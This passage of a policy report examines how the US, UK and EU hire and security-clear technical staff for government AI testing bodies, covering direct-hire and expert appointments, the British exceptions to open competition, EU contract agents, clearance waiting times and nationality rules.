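Experts' pay cannot exceed the base rate for GS-15, step 10, which is about $33,000 below the cap for ordinary staff. But experts may waive federal pay, and an unpaid expert can keep drawing a salary from an outside employer, although most federal employees may not accept outside pay for their government work. This saves the agency money and spares the expert a pay cut, but it can also mean that a company is paying someone who advises the government on AI. The normal conflict-of-interest rules still apply.

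### Three candidates

An IPA assignment is the natural choice for a computer science professor who wants to spend two years at a testing centre, because the professor can keep the university post and salary, and the university and the centre can share the cost. The university may object to losing a teacher, and one expert told LawAI that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for an assignment even when they give plenty of notice. If the university refuses, or the centre only needs help with one evaluation, the centre can hire the professor under the Schedule A faculty category for up to 130 days a year. This does not require an agreement between the two institutions, but the centre would have to pay the professor itself.

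An engineer at an AI company has fewer good options. An IPA assignment is unavailable because the company is for-profit. If the engineer wants to stay with the company, an expert appointment could work for occasional advice, but not for a year of ordinary model testing. The critical-need category allows ordinary testing for at most 60 days. An exchange programme would allow longer service, if the agency had one. To test models full-time, the engineer will usually have to resign and apply through direct hire, which means accepting federal pay, meeting the degree requirement and sorting out any company shares. Special Government Employee status loosens some ethics rules, but only for people who serve at most 130 days a year, so it would not help with a full-time job.

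The third candidate works at a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, such as METR, which LawAI considers likely to be eligible for the IPA. An assignment would let this researcher do the centre's regular work full-time and return to the nonprofit afterwards. If the researcher joined the nonprofit only last month, the agency has to wait until they have worked there for 90 days, but it can negotiate in the meantime. The nonprofit's contracts with AI companies may still create a conflict of interest. An independent researcher with the same skills could not use the IPA, since they have no employer to lend them, and would need direct hire, Schedule A or an expert appointment.

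In all three cases, the manager should ask what the person will do before asking how quickly each route works, because a fast appointment is of little use if its terms forbid the work.

### The AI talent surge

The largest trial of these powers in AI recruitment took place under the Biden administration. The October 2023 order started a "National AI Talent Surge". For the surge, OPM granted direct-hire authority and allowed excepted appointments of up to four years for temporary AI staff. The White House's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) describes the results up to spring 2024.

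The government had little trouble attracting applicants. In the month after the order, AI-related applications to its technology recruitment programmes rose by an average of 288% over earlier periods. The US Digital Service, a White House team of senior technologists, drew 3,109 new applicants, including 507 with AI or related expertise. It hired 23 people, less than 1% of its new applicants.

Federal agencies hired more than 150 people for AI and "AI-enabling" roles between 30 October 2023 and 31 March 2024. For anyone who applied because of the order and started work in that period, the hiring process took at most five months. This is an upper limit for successful applicants only, so it doesn't show the average hiring time and is weak evidence of how much time direct hire saved.

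About 30% of the vacancy notices for these roles used direct hire, including those for a planned 50-person AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security. Some of the others were presumably for jobs outside the six listed occupations. Even so, agencies with a faster way to hire do not always seem to use it.

The Tech to Gov job fairs may be a more useful example, because agencies hired faster there by organising the work better, which any agency can do without waiting for Congress. At the fairs, agencies sorted through applicants together and held screening calls, and some made tentative offers on the spot. The autumn event, where 32 agencies presented about 100 roles to 4,500 prospective applicants, led to more than 100 hires.

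The totals do not show how many model testers the government gained. "AI-enabling" roles included lawyers, product managers and recruiters, and many of the technical staff were hired to build services, not to monitor AI companies. New staff also needed tools. In a survey of 161 federal employees, about half said they lacked the data, software or computing resources to build, test or audit AI.

Most of the recruits did not last long in government. Bennett interviewed Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 AI experts in under a year, for *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (TIME, April 2025). Quirarte estimated that about 10% were still in federal jobs. This is one person's estimate, and she had resigned 23 days into the new administration, but several other former officials also told Bennett that most of the recruits had quickly lost their posts.

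The way recent AI staff were hired made them easy to dismiss. Employees on probation have weak protection against dismissal, and term employees have no lasting claim to the job. The administration dismissed large numbers of both. About a quarter of the federal job adverts that asked for AI skills between 2016 and early 2025 dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Many of the people hired through these adverts were therefore still on probation when the cuts began. Direct hire would not have protected them, because it shortens the selection process without removing the probationary period.

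President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The four-year excepted appointments existed to carry out that order, so a manager who finds them in an old hiring guide should ask OPM whether they are still available. Candidates may also want to ask how long their probation lasts and who can end the appointment.

### CAISI's call for experts

In its call of 19 December 2025, CAISI used one short form for federal jobs, guest-researcher arrangements and nonprofit collaborations, so people could register interest without working out which authority would fit them. The centre also promised flexible hours and the usual federal benefits.

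Each of the three candidates above had a possible route into the work. The engineer could have applied for a federal job, and the nonprofit researcher could have joined one of the collaborations. The professor might have become a guest researcher, who normally works at NIST while remaining employed by another institution. People who wanted one of the federal jobs could not apply through the call itself and had to wait for the adverts. In February, applicants for the standards post had less than three weeks to apply.

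The opening was brief, and all six teams were closed to recruits by the end of September 2026. NIST still listed one outside route, to the Applied Systems team, which measures how AI performs in real use. That route is through the National Academies' Research Associateship Program, which has application rounds in February and August. A cyber specialist who had registered an interest in December had no equivalent route.

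### Should Congress add another authority?

Mahmood wants Congress to let agency heads or chief AI officers hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" each. The proposal is modeled on a 2003 power that lets the Pentagon appoint a limited number of experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay them above the normal range. An agency could approach a researcher at an AI company, agree on a salary and appoint them without ranking candidates or proving that the job differed from the work of existing staff.

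LawAI proposes a narrower hiring authority for AI emergencies. It argues that this would save personnel offices from comparing several imperfect authorities while a crisis developed, and would encourage them to recruit and vet people in advance. OPM could create part of this itself by adding a category to Schedule A, probably faster than Congress could pass a law. But statutes largely fix pay, so Congress would have to act if the aim is to compete with company salaries.

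LawAI also suggests opening the IPA to companies that employ AI security specialists, with safeguards against undue influence. Mahmood proposes extending a Pentagon exchange scheme for private-sector staff to AI roles across the government. Either change would help engineers who want to serve for a year without resigning, but it would also place people with continuing ties to AI companies inside the bodies that test those companies' models.

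Another hiring authority probably wouldn't change much, because NIST already has a special one. It can appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal rules, although this power expires five years after its enactment. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would raise the limit to 30 and extend the power to the end of 2035. But the 15 posts serve the whole of NIST, so the AI centre has to share them with other laboratories.

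Jay Obernolte's House bill would give the centre its own hiring authority. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 scientific, engineering and professional staff for the centre and pay each of them up to the vice president's salary, currently $292,300, which is $95,100 above the ordinary cap. Filling all 15 posts at the top rate would cost about $4.4 million a year, almost half of the centre's present $10 million allocation but less than a quarter of the $20 million a year that the bill would authorise. The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none.

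Brookings objects that short-term recruitment cannot replace permanent technical staff. Existing employees can wait for a temporary expert to leave, and the agency has to start again. The Brookings analysis concerns the use of AI in government, but a testing team faces the same risk. Appointments under a special authority need not be short, but they often come with less job security. LawAI recommends exempting its proposed appointments from the normal rules on dismissal so that an agency could quickly remove people who do the job badly. After 2025, candidates may reasonably worry that a future administration would use the same exemption to remove people who had done nothing wrong.

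Looser rules also make favouritism easier. A manager who can hire anybody, at almost any salary, might pick a former colleague over a better candidate they don't know. Publishing the salaries and having outside specialists assess the candidates would reduce that risk without bringing back the full ranking process.

For CAISSI, the House bill has the strongest case because it combines higher pay with posts reserved for the centre and authorises more money, though Congress would still have to appropriate it. A government-wide power to hire 20 experts per agency would do more for departments that have no special hiring authority. Neither measure would create a vacancy by itself, and the manager would still have to take each post to the strategic hiring committee unless the national security exception applied or the department head approved the hire directly.

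## Hiring outside standard recruitment in Britain and the European Union

British managers have fewer legal routes than American ones because one rule covers almost the whole civil service. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select people on merit after fair and open competition, unless an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, allows an exception. AISI has used exceptions to hire engineers, researchers and heads of teams. The EU AI Office also avoids the European Commission's standard procedure by hiring technologists on fixed-term contracts instead of as permanent officials, but it has recruited far more slowly than AISI.

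### The British rule and its exceptions

Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018), merit means that the job goes to the best available person, judged against the department's published criteria. Fairness means assessing every candidate objectively and in the same way. Openness means advertising the post and letting anyone apply, so a manager can't hire even an outstanding engineer without a competition. A panel of at least two people ranks the suitable candidates, and the department must offer the job to the highest-ranked. The department also needs the Commission's approval to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary, since advertising the higher figure might have attracted better applicants.

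Section 12 of the Act lets the regulator exempt a post from this procedure if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the post is part of a government employment scheme, such as one for veterans. The regulator has defined ten exceptions, and three suit AI specialists. Exception 1 covers temporary jobs that are too urgent or too short for a full competition. Exception 3 covers secondments from outside employers, and Exception 4 covers highly specialist skills the civil service lacks. Each of the three normally allows an appointment of up to two years.

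Departments can apply most exceptions themselves, and the regulator audits them later. But the regulator must approve senior appointments in advance, and it judges seniority by salary as well as grade. The salary threshold is the bottom of the pay band for directors. Kate Owen, the regulator's chief executive, put this at £97,000 in 2024 in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*.

AISI's technical pay passes that figure at level 5, which starts at £105,000. Base salaries at every technical level are well below the figure, but AISI software engineers appear on the regulator's list of director-level exceptions, so the regulator must be counting the technical allowance. Because of the allowance, an engineer at level 5 or above needs the same approval as a director.

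### Class Approvals at AISI

AISI took its hiring problem to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people AISI wanted were used to going from application to onboarding in about a week. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI then belonged to, made a business case for exceptions, arguing that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

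The regulator let AISI pilot "Class Approvals", which allow a department to hire several people by exception before it knows who they will be, without asking about each one. The first approval covered a small number of recruits and limited the types of role and the method of selection. Candidates had to pass technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on its appointments, and the regulator checked that they met the conditions. Once satisfied, the regulator expanded the pilot, raised DSIT's allowance of exceptions and offered the method to other organisations.

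Applicants might not have noticed much difference from an ordinary competition. One AI Safety Institute (AISI) advert for research engineers, which closed on 28 August 2024, was labelled "Temporary (not fair and open)", but it was public and set out up to six selection stages. These included a coding test to be completed within 72 hours, a take-home task and several interviews. AISI sifted applications as they arrived instead of waiting for the closing date. An exception probably saves the most time here, because AISI can make an offer to a strong candidate before it has seen everyone else.

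The regulator gave no figure for the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own hiring times, so the week is only what candidates expected. It would be hard to achieve, since AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, still listed six stages.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs standard competitions. For its *Research Engineer, AISI* post, it published every selection criterion and told applicants how to complain to the regulator, but it could not sponsor visas. Its *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)* advert, for a manager to cover parental leave, set a closing date of 15 February 2026, with screening interviews starting three days later and final interviews in the week of 9 March. The advert also gives an earlier closing date of 4 January, presumably because AISI extended the deadline. The timetable allowed less than four weeks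 between the later closing date and final interviews, so an open competition can move fairly fast once applications close if the panel books its interviews in advance.

### How many people AISI hired this way

Twice a year the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, publishes the names of people whom departments appointed at director-level pay under class or bulk approvals. A bulk approval covers a group of people the department has already named. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) covers April to September 2025, plus a few appointments notified in October. Fifteen of its 33 entries are for AISI, including the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and research and software engineers.

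All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments. The other 18 people on the list were secondees, 12 of them lawyers on loan to the competition regulator. So AISI was the only body on the list that used a class or bulk approval to hire its own staff at this level of pay.

The true number of exceptions at AISI is higher because the list leaves out people whose names are confidential and anyone paid less than the threshold, whom the department could appoint without asking for approval. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request gives an idea of these lower-paid appointments. The department made 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and three in August, all but one below the senior civil service, and said many of its recent exceptions were AISI technical staff. AISI's research unit had about 120 people by early 2026, but nobody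 has published the share who were appointed by exception.

Exceptions are common elsewhere in government. Departments made 6,977 in 2023–24, according to *Appointments row* (Civil Service World, 2024), equal to about 7% of the 98,328 civil service appointments that *Civil service appointments down by 38%* (Markson, 2025) reported for the same year. The regulator decides only a small fraction of cases. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) reported that the regulator considered 442 between January and November 2025, including 176 at director level or above. AISI's arrangement is unusual because AISI has advance permission to hire people it has not yet found.

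### When the two years run out

Most of the fifteen AISI appointments on the list will end in 2027. AISI can't simply make these people permanent, because the regulator allows that only for junior administrative and industrial grades. The exception for rehiring former civil servants applies only to people who were originally hired through fair and open competition. A second exception within 12 months of the first needs approval.

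AISI can ask the regulator for an extension, which other AI specialists have received. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), covering October 2025, lists 12-month extensions for an AI and robotics adviser at DSIT and for the Ministry of Defence's chief data and AI officer. AISI does not appear in that list or the January 2026 list, but few of the people it hired in 2024 would have finished two years by then.

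The other way to stay is to win an open competition for a similar post. AISI then has to appoint the best candidate, who may be someone else, and the standard nationality rules could exclude some of its current staff. A manager should probably decide which route to take at least six months before a term ends. Departments sometimes miss these dates. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), covering January 2026, includes two retrospective approvals, for a government lawyer and a Treasury secondee. The Commission can make such an appointment lawful afterwards, but the department's breach still counts in an audit.

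The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published in July 2026, announced that DSIT's work would move to other departments and that the Cabinet Office would take over AISI. The regulator had raised the exception allowance for DSIT, so the Cabinet Office should get written confirmation that AISI's approvals still apply.

### Staff categories at the EU AI Office

The AI Office hires under the staff rules of the European Commission, which uses four main categories.

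| Category | Who employs them | How long they serve | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | The Commission | No end date | Core posts, usually filled through EU-wide competitions |
| Temporary agent | The Commission | A set period | Vacant posts or highly specialised tasks |
| Contract agent | The Commission | Up to six years for specialist work | Extra capacity where there are too few officials |
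| Seconded national expert | A home employer, usually a national authority | Normally up to four years | Knowledge from the member states |

The definitions of temporary and contract agents come from a European Commission recruitment notice (2026). Seconded national experts are the closest EU equivalent to American IPA assignees. Their home employers keep paying their salaries and the Commission adds a living allowance, so an expert from a national cybersecurity agency could join for two years without giving up a job at home. The scheme is of little use for recruiting from AI companies because it is mainly for staff of public employers.

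The AI Office has mostly advertised for technology specialists as contract agents. Contract agents do not have to go through the long competitions for permanent officials, but hiring them has still been slow.

### The AI Office's recruitment record

The first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described those posts as still "undergoing recruitment" on 12 December, more than eight months later, though some of the specialists may have started work by then. The AI Office eventually hired 27 technology specialists through the March round and another in July, Transformer reported.

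Senior posts took longer to fill. Applications to become lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but in autumn 2025 the office still had no adviser and no head of its safety unit. By the time its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

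Total headcount also grew less than planned. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen put the total at just over 140. Either the office hired fewer people than it intended or some staff left.

Politis counted 71 people in the two units that do most of the enforcement, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The office plans to add about 40 more in 2027, depending on the EU's budget negotiations. That would bring the total to about 111, little more than half of the 200 that Axel Voss called for. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the new posts are open to lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technologists, so it is uncertain how many of the new staff will test models.

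A technologist who wanted one of these jobs had to go through several steps:

1. Register in the database of the EU's central personnel selection office.
2. Send the AI Office a separate form by 8 September 2026.
3. Wait for a vacancy. Staff then search the forms for the closest matches.
4. If selected, take multiple-choice tests, attend an interview, or both. Nobody can start work without passing the tests.
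5. If offered the job, accept a one-year contract, which the office can extend up to a total of six years.

Someone who applied at the deadline for a job that opens in December 2027 would wait 15 months, and passing the tests does not guarantee an offer. An engineer with other options is unlikely to wait that long. The office could at least tell strong applicants early which posts it has money for.

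### Comparing speed and accountability

AISI has hired technical staff much faster than the AI Office, partly because of its exceptions and partly because it has more money, pays more and can hire from a wider range of nationalities. The AI Office also hires outside the standard procedure, but this does not guarantee speed, because its contract agents still have to wait for a budget, a vacancy and a general test. AISI asked its regulator to approve a process designed for AI specialists, while the AI Office uses one designed for contract staff in general.

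One advantage of the EU contracts is that staff can stay longer. A contract agent is initially guaranteed only one year but can stay for six years without a new legal exception. An AISI recruit appointed by exception needs the regulator's permission to stay beyond two years. This matters because an enforcement case against a large company could easily last longer than that.

Britain gives the public more information about individual appointments than the EU does. Anyone can look up the name, job title and contract length of AISI's highest-paid temporary recruits. In Brussels, the staffing figures have come out partly through questions in the European Parliament, such as the one Pisonero Hernández reported.

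Publishing names does not make AISI accountable to Parliament for how well it works. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of British MPs, complained to AISI's director that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date during a parliamentary recess, when members were unavailable.

### Do exceptions favour insiders?

British exceptions carry the same risk of favouritism as the looser American hiring powers, and the concern predates AISI. In *Suspending open and fair competition for Brexit is a worrying development*, the FDA, the senior civil servants' union, objected to an earlier scheme that let departments hire temporary Brexit staff in bulk for up to three years, on salaries as high as £142,500.

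The issue returned in 2024, when people with links to the Labour Party received civil service posts by exception soon after the party won the general election. The regulator reviewed the exceptions that departments had made under their own powers in July and August. It was "largely satisfied" with their processes and found that they had used fewer exceptions than usual. It also told departments to justify each exception clearly and have more than one person authorise it. In a follow-up that began in December 2025, the regulator found that about half of the organisations had fully adopted its recommendations and the rest had partly adopted them, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* page.

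Professional acquaintance is probably a bigger risk at AISI than party politics. The field is small, and many of AISI's senior staff came from the same few companies and universities as the people they recruit, so they have likely worked with some applicants or know applicants' former colleagues.

AISI's safeguards work fairly well against hiring people who can't do the job. Candidates can't easily pass a coding test through charm, and several interviewers would have to overlook a weak performance. The regulator can also reduce or withdraw the allowance if AISI ignores the conditions.

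The safeguards offer less protection to an equally good applicant whom nobody at AISI knows. In an open competition, panel members must declare any prior knowledge of a candidate, and a rejected applicant can complain to the regulator, but the regulator does not accept complaints about appointments by exception. In its published account of AISI's conditions, the regulator mentions interviews and reporting but no rule on declaring personal connections. That account is not an independent evaluation, because the regulator helped to design the scheme.

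No published evidence shows that AISI has favoured insiders, but the published lists of appointees could not reveal this, because they omit how many people applied and whether those appointed were referred. For each hiring round, AISI could publish the number of applicants and the number of appointees who were referred, without naming anyone. It could also require interviewers to declare which candidates they know. Neither step would add more than a few hours to a hire.

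## Security clearances and nationality rules

Even after an agency has chosen a recruit and found a legal way to appoint them, the recruit may have to wait months for permission to see classified material. According to US government figures, the average wait for a Top Secret decision is almost five months, or about eight for defence contractors. Only US citizens can get a clearance. In the UK, AISI takes people of almost any nationality into technical posts, but it usually wants them to have lived in Britain for years before they do the most sensitive work.

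### Which monitoring work needs a clearance

Much model testing does not require a security clearance. An unreleased model is a company's trade secret, which a tester can handle under a confidentiality agreement. The AI Security Institute, whose technical staff work with unreleased models, does not require vetting for every role. Open-weight models are public, and research on statistics or automated scoring rarely involves state secrets.

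Other work draws on government secrets or creates new ones. An analyst may need intercepted messages to find out whether a foreign group is using a model to write malware. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* covers the National Security Agency, which collects such messages. A specialist testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon may have to check its answers against secret weapons research, and a list of the correct answers could help an attacker. Staff who judge whether a company can protect its model files from foreign spies need to know how those spies work.

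Clearance requirements can differ a lot within one organisation. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advert for chemical and biological work made the job conditional on getting and keeping the highest common British clearance. *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, for the institute's cyber team, required only a criminal record check and the baseline civil service check, with a strong preference for people who could pass the next level up.

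Requiring a clearance for routine testing jobs, in case it proves useful, excludes good candidates for little benefit. This may change, since American model testing shifted towards classified work in 2026. LawAI recommends roughly that crisis responders get clearances in advance, because nobody can predict which secrets a crisis will involve.

### American levels, times and prices

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm its release could do. Some intelligence is also "sensitive compartmented information" (SCI), which agencies keep in separate access systems and show only to people with further approval. The Department of Energy has its own L and Q clearances, which matter for tests involving nuclear weapons. Even with the right clearance, people may see only the information they need for their work.

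In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides the clearance process into phases. In the initiation phase, the candidate fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators then check records and, especially for Top Secret, interview the candidate, relatives, colleagues and neighbours. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of these investigations. In the adjudication phase, an official decides whether to grant the clearance, and most agencies decide for their own employees. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds a sensitive post.

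The times below come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, and from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of vetting reform.

| Measure, 2026 | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary permission to start work | 11 days | 24 days |
| Full process, fastest 90% of government cases (projected for April to June) | 82 days | 146 days |
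| Government target for the full process | 40 days | 75 days |
| Full process, all cases for Pentagon contractors | 197 days | 243 days |

The government average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. It also includes a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026). A 35-year-old machine learning researcher who has studied abroad and worked with colleagues from ten countries probably takes longer to check than an 18-year-old recruit. The contractor figures are a safer basis for planning, but they are also an imperfect match, because Pentagon officials adjudicate those cases and Commerce would normally adjudicate a CAISSI employee's case itself. Adjudication takes up 126 of the 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance.

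Older figures on how long clearances take are less reliable. GAO checked timeliness data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 86% of it inaccurate, a third of it by at least 20%. Much of what the government told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. Officials told GAO they had corrected the main calculation error for data from fiscal 2025 onwards.

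LawAI put the cost of a new Top Secret clearance at over $5,000. Under the current DCSA price list (2025), agencies outside the Pentagon pay $5,890 for the investigation, or $6,361 with priority. A Secret investigation costs $455 and has no priority option. Checks abroad add $990, and an extra interview in a Secret case adds $1,056, so a Secret investigation of a candidate with a complicated history could cost $2,501. These fees are small next to salaries. A researcher at the federal pay cap costs about $16,400 a month, so one idle month costs the agency almost three times as much as a Top Secret investigation.

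### Where cases get stuck

Clearance investigations take a lot of labour, and the backlog has grown. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had 98,000 pending cases in January 2026 and over 152,000 by the spring quarter. Military recruitment and follow-up work on people who already hold clearances both contributed to the increase. Investigations had been getting faster, but the council expects the backlog to slow them.

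DCSA sent back 2.9% of applications in the spring quarter for faults such as missing fingerprints or incomplete forms, and each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. A security officer can prevent most of these rejections by checking the form with the candidate before submission.

Foreign contacts are harder to avoid in AI than in most fields. *Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied 217 leading AI researchers in the United States and found that, whatever their background, they collaborated abroad most often with researchers in China. An American engineer with no foreign relatives may therefore still have many contacts to declare. Declaring them need not end the application, but it gives investigators more to check. LawAI also found that agencies can reach different decisions under the same national guidelines.

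Agencies differ most visibly in how they treat past drug use. The guidelines set no fixed period of abstinence and tell officials to consider the whole person. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others disregard use from several years ago. Officials often treat use in the year before the application as disqualifying, including cannabis use that was legal under state law. Some agencies grant waivers for people they badly need, but without consistent criteria. Federal law bars anyone who is addicted to drugs or currently uses them illegally from getting a clearance, and agency heads cannot waive that rule.

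A recruit who already has a clearance may also have to wait. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's decisions, but LawAI heard that this can take weeks or months, even when the old clearance is higher than the new job requires. Transfers within the Pentagon take up to two days, so the task itself does not require weeks. Someone who left classified contracting work more than 24 months ago needs a new clearance. SCI access can add another delay. NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors, reports that an industry representative complained at a March 2026 meeting that problems with nominating people for SCI access had gone unresolved for over a year.

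### Starting before the final decision

About 80% of the people agencies vet can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council. An agency first reviews the applicant's form, fingerprints and the most useful records, and accepts the remaining risk while the investigation continues. Only about half of agencies supplied data. The total also includes many low-risk jobs, so the share for Top Secret posts may be lower.

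A recruit who has started work may still need an interim clearance to see classified information. This is a provisional decision, made before the investigation is complete, and it can save several months. One of LawAI's interviewees said the Pentagon had cut the time for these to days or weeks. But some agencies use interim clearances much more than others, and some restrict holders so tightly that the clearance is of little use. Before relying on one, a manager should ask the security office which systems and meetings the recruit could access with it. The agency can also withdraw the clearance if the investigation finds a problem, so no evaluation should depend on a single person with interim access.

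### Non-citizens in the United States

The citizenship rule excludes a large part of the research workforce. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates awarded by American universities in 2022, but only 11% of the bachelor's degrees. The rule therefore makes it much harder to hire research scientists than junior engineers.

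These figures cover graduates in a broad group of subjects, including mechanical engineering, rather than people now working on AI. CSET found that 70% of the 217 leading researchers it studied were born or educated abroad, 50 of them with origins in China. But CSET did not establish their citizenship, and some have probably become Americans. Neither source gives the exact share of today's AI researchers who are ineligible, but a manager hiring new doctoral graduates can expect more than half to be ineligible.

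CSET cites a finding that about 74% of foreign-born graduates from leading AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship. But permanent residence does not make them eligible for a clearance, and citizenship usually takes years longer. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States was still keeping top Chinese-origin AI researchers, although more of their peers seemed to be choosing to remain in China.

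Non-citizens can still contribute to government testing. Ordinary federal hiring competitions exclude them, but a researcher at a university or nonprofit can design open tests, review a centre's methods or study open-weight models under a collaboration agreement. For classified work, the government can sometimes grant a non-citizen limited access to specific information, but this falls short of a clearance, and a manager could not rely on it to staff a testing team.

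### AISI and British residence rules

Britain relies more on residence than on citizenship. AISI sponsors visas for technical staff, but its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's stricter nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain. The residence periods below come from AISI's careers page.

| Check | Typical purpose | Usual UK residence |
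|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work and criminal record | None listed |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Posts that terrorists could exploit | At least 2 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to Secret material | At least 2 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent access to Top Secret material | At least 10 years |

An engineer who moves from San Francisco to London can join AISI in a post that needs only the baseline check. Some research posts would be closed to them, such as the strategic awareness role advertised on IT Jobs Watch, which required SC and a willingness to undergo DV. A recruit from abroad on one of AISI's 24-month appointments may reach two years of residence only as the contract ends.

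AISI is mostly less open on nationality for posts that need the top level of clearance. Its chemical and biological post was limited to certain nationalities because of the clearance it needed. For a similar post requiring Developed Vetting (DV), the Alan Turing Institute asked applicants to state their nationality at birth and any second nationality, and to confirm ten years of residence. The required period of residence can be unclear, as another AISI advert put it at around five years. A candidate who has lived in Britain for six years may want to ask the vetting staff before ruling the job out.

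### One recruit, three posts

If an American engineer submits a complete form on 4 January 2027 and can start immediately, the averages above give these dates.

| | No clearance | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts open work | 15 January | 15 January | 28 January |
| Cleared, at the government average | Not needed | 27 March | 30 May |
| Cleared, at the contractor average | Not needed | 20 July | 4 September |

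The start date in the first column assumes the moderate-risk background check that many federal posts require, so someone might start sooner in a lower-risk post. All the start dates are rough because agencies measure preliminary decisions differently. If the Top Secret post also needs SCI access, LawAI's range of six months to over a year would put the final approval between July 2027 and sometime in 2028.

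The difference matters because open models have been catching up with closed ones within months. An engineer hired in January to assess a dangerous skill in a closed model could still be waiting for Top Secret access in September, when anyone might be able to download a model with that skill. If the agency makes the engineer wait for clearance before starting, it also loses seven months of unclassified work.

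### Useful work during the wait

A manager can avoid much of this loss by separating the secret parts of a test from the rest. In a cyber evaluation, an engineer without a clearance can use publicly known flaws to build the sealed environment, connect the model to its tools and write the scoring code. A cleared colleague then adds tasks based on intelligence and runs the same code on a classified network. The team can publish the method and put the sensitive results in a classified annex.

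This arrangement has drawbacks. If the code fails on a secret task, the cleared colleague may not be able to explain why, and has to invent a harmless task that causes the same fault. The team needs at least two people with clearances, because one must check the other's results. The company must also agree to let its model run on a classified network. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined, so the security office should decide before the work starts which data belongs on which side and who can approve moving it.

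While they wait for clearance, new recruits can also repeat published evaluations, measure how well human experts do on the same tasks, or check whether automated scorers agree with people. This work is useful even if clearance never comes. The offer letter should state what the recruit will do in the meantime and whether they can stay in a post that doesn't require clearance if they are refused, because few specialists will leave a stable job without knowing this.

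### How far to relax the checks

The security case for strict vetting is strong. A government testing team brings together unreleased models, details of how to defeat their safeguards, and official knowledge about weapons. One disloyal or careless employee could give away all three. The questions about foreign contacts address a real danger that a coding test can't detect, because a hostile government can threaten even a loyal researcher's relatives.

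LawAI wants agencies to create an emergency fast track for AI specialists, pay for more investigators, and run clearance and employment checks at the same time. According to its strategic plan, DCSA already plans to make virtual interviews the default and keep a single vetting record for each person. Some agencies let software decide simple cases, which saves weeks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* reports that a presidential memorandum orders a reserve of outside AI experts. This could allow agencies to clear people before they need them.

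A faster track for AI specialists would delay other applicants unless Congress also funded more investigators. Agencies could instead start with changes that keep the same standards, such as promptly accepting each other's clearances and running separate checks at the same time.

Making the initial checks lighter and relying on continuous vetting to catch problems later would be riskier. Continuous vetting does find things nobody had reported, but the number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor".

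LawAI proposes shorter look-back periods for drug use by AI specialists, or waivers where an agency documents that it needs the person's skills and that the benefit clearly outweighs the risk. Supporters can point out that AI companies already trust many of these people with valuable secrets. But an analyst the same agency rejected for the same conduct would have good reason to object. Agencies could at least publish their look-back periods, so that an engineer who used cannabis in California eight months ago would know whether to apply now or wait.

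## Handling ties to AI companies

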